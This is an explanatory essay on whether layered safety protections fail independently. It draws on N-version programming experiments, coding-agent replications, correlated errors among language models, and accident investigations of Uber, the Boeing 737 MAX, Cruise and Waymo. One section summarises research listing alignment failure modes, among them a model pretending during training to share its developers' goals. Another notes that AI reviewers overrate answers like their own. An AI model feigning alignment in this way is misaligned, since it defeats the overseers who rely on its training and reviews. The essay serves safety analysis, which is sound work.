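1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
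2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows p_A, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

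The probability that a two-layer system fails on a given demand is at most the probability that layer A fails on that demand multiplied by the probability that layer B is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand. The bound is conservative because it is calculated as if an imperfect B failed every time A does.

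Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose she thinks the developers are equally likely to be very good or rather poor. Good developers would give p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, while poor ones would give 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 10 in a million, but averaging the product over the two cases gives about 18 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this by estimating just three quantities.

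For the delivery vehicle, A could be the main driving software and B a simple emergency brake. Perfection covers a channel's whole design, so an emergency brake that starts braking too late on wet leaves is imperfect even if its code has no mistakes. An assessor who knows about this problem should set p_B close to 1, which means B barely lowers the bound. Without that knowledge, an assessor might set p_B at 0.01 and claim the system is 100 times safer than the evidence justifies.

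Evidence for a low p_B could include a precise and trustworthy specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* points out that the probability of perfection is also useful for a single system that must never fail in its lifetime.

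### Shared failure modes in AI alignment

Developers of AI models also rely on layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered seven techniques for keeping highly capable AI systems from causing harm, and asked which of them would fail under the same conditions. To show why this matters, they gave the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

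They then compared the techniques against seven failure modes. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods. One uses people's ratings of a model's answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the following conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
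- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

A company that used all three would therefore have less protection than the number suggests. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which have mostly different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the only failure mode the two techniques share is that good behaviour might not carry over to new situations.

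One recommendation is to prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are less reliable by themselves. Suppose a company has one protection that fails 10% of the time. If it adds a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If it instead adds one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, that chance is 2%.

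Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each technique from the literature and ran no experiments, so their comparison identifies possible common causes but can't give a value for q_cc. They also count every failure mode equally, though some may be much more likely than others.

### The dispute over numbers

In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had usually offered an example with a plausible answer, and had not run experiments or checked the method against past cases.

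Graydon and Holloway took several of these examples and changed the inputs. In one, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods could hide one very weak claim among many strong ones. If 19 claims each have 95% confidence and one has 10%, their average is still about 91%.

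Averages also depend on how people divide the argument into claims. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because assessors calculate confidence only after checking the logic and dealing with every defeater. A claim with 10% confidence would fail the earlier check, so assessors would not average it with the others. For the incomplete hazard list, their rule multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result falls sharply when that confidence does. They consider the example of splitting a claim contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign should give less confidence than the whole.

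The reply deals well with absurdly weak claims. It is less convincing for moderately weak ones, because an assessor might accept a claim with 70% confidence, and its weakness would then barely show in an average of 20 claims. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to such claims, but this works only if people look at the individual figures and not just the total. They also offer no experiment or historical study, so the NASA report's main complaint still stands. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in their own network example as "plucked from the air".

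Verbal estimates can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby use both cases to argue that numbers can sharpen thinking or suppress judgement. Their rules are most useful for finding which assumption affects the result most, since that comparison can be informative even when the inputs are rough.

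### Which layers resist numbers

| Layer | What people can count | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Damaged programs that the verifier rejects | Whether the specification and the model are right |
| Simulation testing | Simulated failures, and differences from paired physical tests | Whether the results hold in conditions nobody compared |
| Human oversight | Response times and planted faults that a supervisor catches | How she will perform in a real emergency after years without one |
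| Ethics review | Changes that the panel obtains | Whether the risk is fair |

Confidence in formal verification is harder to quantify than the method's precision suggests, because the remaining doubt is mostly about the specification, which has no failure rate to count. Simulation and human oversight produce plenty of data, but applying that data to new conditions takes judgement. Independence is also hard to quantify, and Sakharov treats independence, diversity and how easily people can test a protection as things to assess from evidence about each hazard.

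Ethics review is the hardest layer to quantify, and a panel's approval should not be included when the layers' doubts are multiplied together. But the panel needs to know how much doubt there is about the other layers. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for this averages the risk if the safety argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument.

Suppose the delivery company's vehicle injures someone on one trip in a million if the company's argument is right, and on one trip in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. If the briefing paper gives only the figure of one in a million, the panel will use a figure about eleven times too low to decide whether children may fairly bear the risk.

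## Whether separately built layers fail separately

Multiplying the doubts about two layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. An obvious way to seek independence is to have separate teams build the layers without talking to each other. Software engineers hoped to get independence this way with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

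### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, by checking 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same mistake from all of them.

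Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, the average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is

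P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance P₁ that exactly one program fails is calculated in a similar way, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would be expected to fail on about 126 inputs. The actual count was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

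Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. In the analysis Knight and Leveson had completed by then, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so working at separate universities had not prevented these faults.

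### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their main arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that experiments at UCLA had given different results.

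Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. UCLA's latest study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed independently, and two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

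The critics had a point about scale, since the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem and never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Their reply reports that groups of three programs with majority voting failed on average about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a good average gives little assurance to someone who has to approve one particular system.

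### Why isolated teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. If two teams work in complete isolation, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets in use gives

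P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the term (E[θ])². That answer is too low unless every input is equally difficult, because the variance is otherwise positive.

Suppose two teams separately write software that detects pedestrians in the delivery vehicle's camera images. Each program misses one person in ten when the sun is low and one in 1,000 otherwise.

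| Situation | People ahead | One program misses | Both programs miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Anything else | 90,000 | 90 | 0.09 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,090 | About 100 |

Each program misses 1.09% of people. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 12 people in 100,000 (1.09% × 1.09%), but they both miss about 100. When one program misses someone, the sun was probably low, which raises the chance that the other misses that person too from 1.09% to about 9.2%. This happens even though the teams never met and shared no mistaken assumption. Unlike the common-cause formula, this model does not require a single event that defeats both programs.

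Voting can make errors more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60% of teams would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong 64.8% of the time.

### Making the difficulties differ

The model changes if the teams use deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, so the variance becomes a covariance:

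P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the delivery company replaces one of its camera programs with one that uses a laser sensor. Low sun doesn't affect the laser, but drizzle does, so this program misses one person in ten in drizzle and one in 1,000 otherwise. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people appear in drizzle, none of them in low sun, the laser program also misses 1.09% overall. But the number of people both programs miss is now only about two (one in low sun, one in drizzle and 0.08 in other conditions), compared with the 12 that independence would give. Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant hardware can also, in theory, fail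 together less often than independence would predict.

Engineers can rarely calculate this benefit in advance, because measuring θ for even one input would take many separately written programs. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, therefore looked for choices that help regardless of the exact numbers. If a manager has no reason to expect a more reliable pair of programs from using method A twice than from using method B twice, she should use each method once, because the mixed pair will on average be at least as reliable.

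They also examined influences that reach both teams, such as a shared set of test cases or a correction to the specification. If an influence tends to help or harm both programs together, drawing it separately for each team is, on average, at least as good as sharing one draw, provided nothing else changes. The delivery company's single day of brake testing is such an influence. If the company picks test days at random and a fifth of them are wet, one shared test misses the wet-road problem 80% of the time. If the proof, the simulator, the supervisors' manual and the ethics briefing each relied on a test from its own randomly chosen day, all four would miss the problem about 41% of the time. Someone at the company would still need to notice that the figures from different days disagreed.

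However, isolating teams can stop them from asking questions that would expose an error in the specification before it harms both programs. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against writing diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

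AI has made extra versions of a program very easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the same specification, with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

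In a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, in 121 both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs were written by different agent systems or in different languages.

Most failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through the corners can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles.

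Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

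Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent system, model and language only once and used a single specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model to think step by step or to be unconventional barely changed how similarly its programs failed. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a safety case most needs an independent check.

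### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

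Nogueira and colleagues found a different pattern in code. The failures of programs written by the strongest models overlapped less with those of other models' programs, although several programs by one strong model still failed alike. Both results may be right, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked whether two wrong models give the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail on the same tests more often than chance would explain. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, and it is unsettled whether correlation generally grows with capability.

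Even if better models' errors overlap more, a pair of better models may still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 10%, while two strong models are each wrong on 4% and both wrong on 3%. The strong pair is safer, but adding the second weak model halves the undetected errors, while adding the second strong model removes only a quarter. A safety case should therefore give the second strong model less credit.

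Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### When one model makes all the evidence

A company could now ask one AI model to write the delivery vehicle's control software, its specification, the simulated scenarios and the safety review. If the model wrongly treats light rain as having little effect on braking, all four can contain the error. The software brakes too late, the specification allows it, the scenarios contain no slippery leaves, and the review approves the result. If a different person requested each part, the safety case would look like the work of four separate teams.

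A proof checker would reject an invalid proof whichever AI wrote it, but it can't correct a wrong braking figure. An AI reviewer might miss the error too. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the Eckhardt and Lee model to a builder and a checker. An error escapes if the builder makes it and the checker misses it, and positive covariance between the two makes this more likely than the product of their rates. He proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors that engineers planted but 40% of those its own model made,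 a ratio of four. If the model makes an error in 5% of its functions, 2% of functions have an undetected error, rather than the 0.5% estimated from the planted errors.

Ghanem also points out that a common standard for independent verification defines independence as having separate technical staff, management and funding. Two companies can meet that definition and still license the same model. Even models from different vendors were probably trained on much of the same public text and code. A safety case should therefore record which model produced each item of evidence, and treat a common model as a shared assumption that needs its own support.

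The most useful checks don't rely on a similar model. Conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can provide such checks for the kinds of fault they cover, and the result of a brake test on wet leaves doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Ghanem leaves authority over the specification with people, since every automated check depends on it. But a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent, so the company should have its reviewers write down their concerns first.

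### Comparing unlike layers

All these measurements compare programs with programs or models with models. Ghanem says that nobody has yet measured whether AI builders, defenders and testers from one model family fail together across all three roles. Few experiments measure how often a proof, a simulator and a human overseer fail together. Because these layers work so differently, different cases may be difficult for each, which would be an advantage under Littlewood and Miller's model. In the X-ray experiments, for example, the human and the AI agents tended to catch different kinds of error. But a proof, a simulator and a person can still all be wrong if they rely on the same misleading brake test.

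The delivery company could measure some of this by planting 100 faults and testing each layer on all of them. If the proof misses 40 and the simulation misses 30, both should miss about 12 of the same faults if they fail independently. If both miss 28, the proof catches only two of the 30 faults that the simulation misses, so it adds hardly anything to the simulation. But the test will rarely cover assumptions that the people planting the faults haven't noticed.

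Such tests also can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in such systems. If two systems are supposed to fail together only once in 100 million demands, engineers would have to observe hundreds of millions of demands to check.

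## What accidents and operating records show

Accident investigators sometimes see how several different kinds of safety layer performed against the same real fault, and their reports can be detailed enough to show which assumption those layers shared.

### An operator who was supposed to be watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lights. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

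| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second |
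| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it alerted the operator and slowed the car gradually. A steady deceleration of 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, but Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

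The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system on.

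Uber could justify the missing pedestrian category, the delayed braking and the disabled factory system only if the operator was watching the road, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

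The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which experiments had already shown to be predictable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance. Less than five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The car had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could have tested its assumption that operators would stay attentive by measuring where they looked on ordinary shifts.

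### A sensor that also distracted the pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has two pilots, but its safety assessment relied on them in much the same way. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

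Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down command. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how well this assumption fitted a cockpit with several alerts going off at once. In a later letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, the NTSB criticised the agency's guidance on how pilots respond to such failures.

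The false reading triggered MCAS and also made the speed and altitude readings unreliable. This set off visual and audible alerts, which made the pilots less likely to deal with the MCAS activation. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said that this combination "never got evaluated in the simulator", according to the news site HeraldNet.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, and that pilots fail to correct a nose-down command one time in 100 when nothing else is wrong. Multiplying these rates gives one crash in ten million flights. But if the alerts raise the pilots' failure rate to one in four, the crash rate is one in 400,000, 25 times as high. Simulator sessions that began with a failed sensor and included every alert it caused could have revealed the difference. The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate how all the possible alerts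 might affect pilots' responses.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

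*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from reports that Cruise commissioned from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent. The car's collision detector wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, and the software responded on that basis. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a Cruise car either stayed where it was after a collision or pulled out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

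Pulling over is often sensible, because a stopped car can block traffic or cause another crash. City officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. But the manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software was no longer tracking the pedestrian. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

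Remote staff could not prevent this. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. Requiring permission would have given a human time to correct the software's mistake, but such a rule would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps.

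The remote staff apparently knew almost immediately that the car had dragged someone, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. On 24 October California suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had failed to mention the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise also recalled its software, and NHTSA says the recall affected 950 vehicles.

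Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman uses Exponent's data to point out that nearly five seconds beforehand, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could lead to a collision. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. The car also had enough room to stop if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so the components apparently worked as designed and the weakness was in the design.

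### When the lights went out

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. This caused a backlog of requests to Waymo's remote staff, the same problem the delivery company would face if 60 vehicles asked for help at once.

Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Some of these confirmations came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has not published how many requests it received or how long cars waited.

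Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. That was weak evidence that they would work in a large one, because waits stay short, with little warning of a problem, until requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

A power cut can also affect the connection to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage disrupted mobile networks, although Waymo mentions only the backlog. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. He also wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A reasonable start would be a drill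 in which hundreds of cars request help at once while part of the phone network is switched off.

### Waymo's crash record

Despite these events, the largest operating record suggests that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58.

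Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would be smaller, at about 74%.

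The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contact, such as a scraped bumper, which human drivers would rarely mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported.

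| | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with any reported injury | Those a person would probably report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, the difference was 81%, very close to Waymo's figure. But the two analyses use quite different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, a figure that covers the whole urban area and includes only police-reported crashes. Waymo still has 90% fewer injury crashes on its own benchmark and 76% fewer on theirs.

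Some of the difference has little to do with driving skill. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less common. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), other critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, partly addresses this objection. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

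Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically reliable result. *Data*, a news report on Waymo in Phoenix, describes one fatal crash in federal records. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was then hit by another car.

Both analyses depend on mileage figures from Waymo, and no other robotaxi company publishes enough data for the same comparison. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets is still strong, because two groups got similar results using different methods and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

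### School buses and closed lanes

Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeated certain mistakes. In September 2025, one of them drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and stop signs out. Waymo's co-chief executive called this an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. But school buses stop on city streets every school day, so a large fleet can encounter them routinely even if a single driver rarely does. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, after several more incidents.

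Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) says the recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the report attributed the problem to cars sometimes failing to recognise a construction zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

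Waymo changed the software, and its cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of them entered a construction zone on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The ban has no end date, and the DMV will not lift it until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

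Remote assistants are unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, because a car that does not recognise that a lane is closed would not request help with it.

### How both records can be true

The most direct explanation is that the 82% figure doesn't cover these failures. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives past construction workers without touching anyone. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles. When Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix in May, federal data included no incidents there related to freeway construction, according to *Data*.

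Even including freeways might barely change the comparison. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips of five miles each. At Waymo's published rate, it would have 3.4 injury crashes, compared with 18.9 for human drivers. Now suppose 100 of those trips meet a closed freeway lane, the car drives into the lane on ten of them, and one in 50 of these entries injures a worker. This adds 0.2 injury crashes. The fleet's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers falls from 82% to 81%, even though one in ten cars that meet a closed lane drives into the area where people are working.

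Human drivers also make this mistake, but for many different reasons. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a layout of cones that causes an error in one car will probably cause it in others. That would explain why three cars entered the same closure in November. For the same reason, a single correction that works can help every car.

The lack of injuries also does not show that driving into a closure is harmless. If Waymo's cars had done it 16 times without hurting anyone, the risk of injury each time could still be as high as 17%, by the same reasoning used for crash-free miles. The uncertainty is larger still because several cars entered together, so the 16 entries were not independent.

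The DMV was therefore right not to accept the average crash rate as sufficient evidence. It had evidence that a specific hazard had returned after a correction, and a low crash rate on city streets could not show that the hazard was gone. Waymo itself says that its crash comparison is not meant to establish that its cars are safe enough, and that this claim rests on its safety case. It would be useful for that safety case to include how many closed lanes the cars encountered and how many they entered, whether or not anyone was hurt.

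### What accident reports leave out

An accident report can show how a failure developed, often to a fraction of a second. Crash rates would not have revealed that Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, or that Cruise's car decided to move before a person could look at the video.

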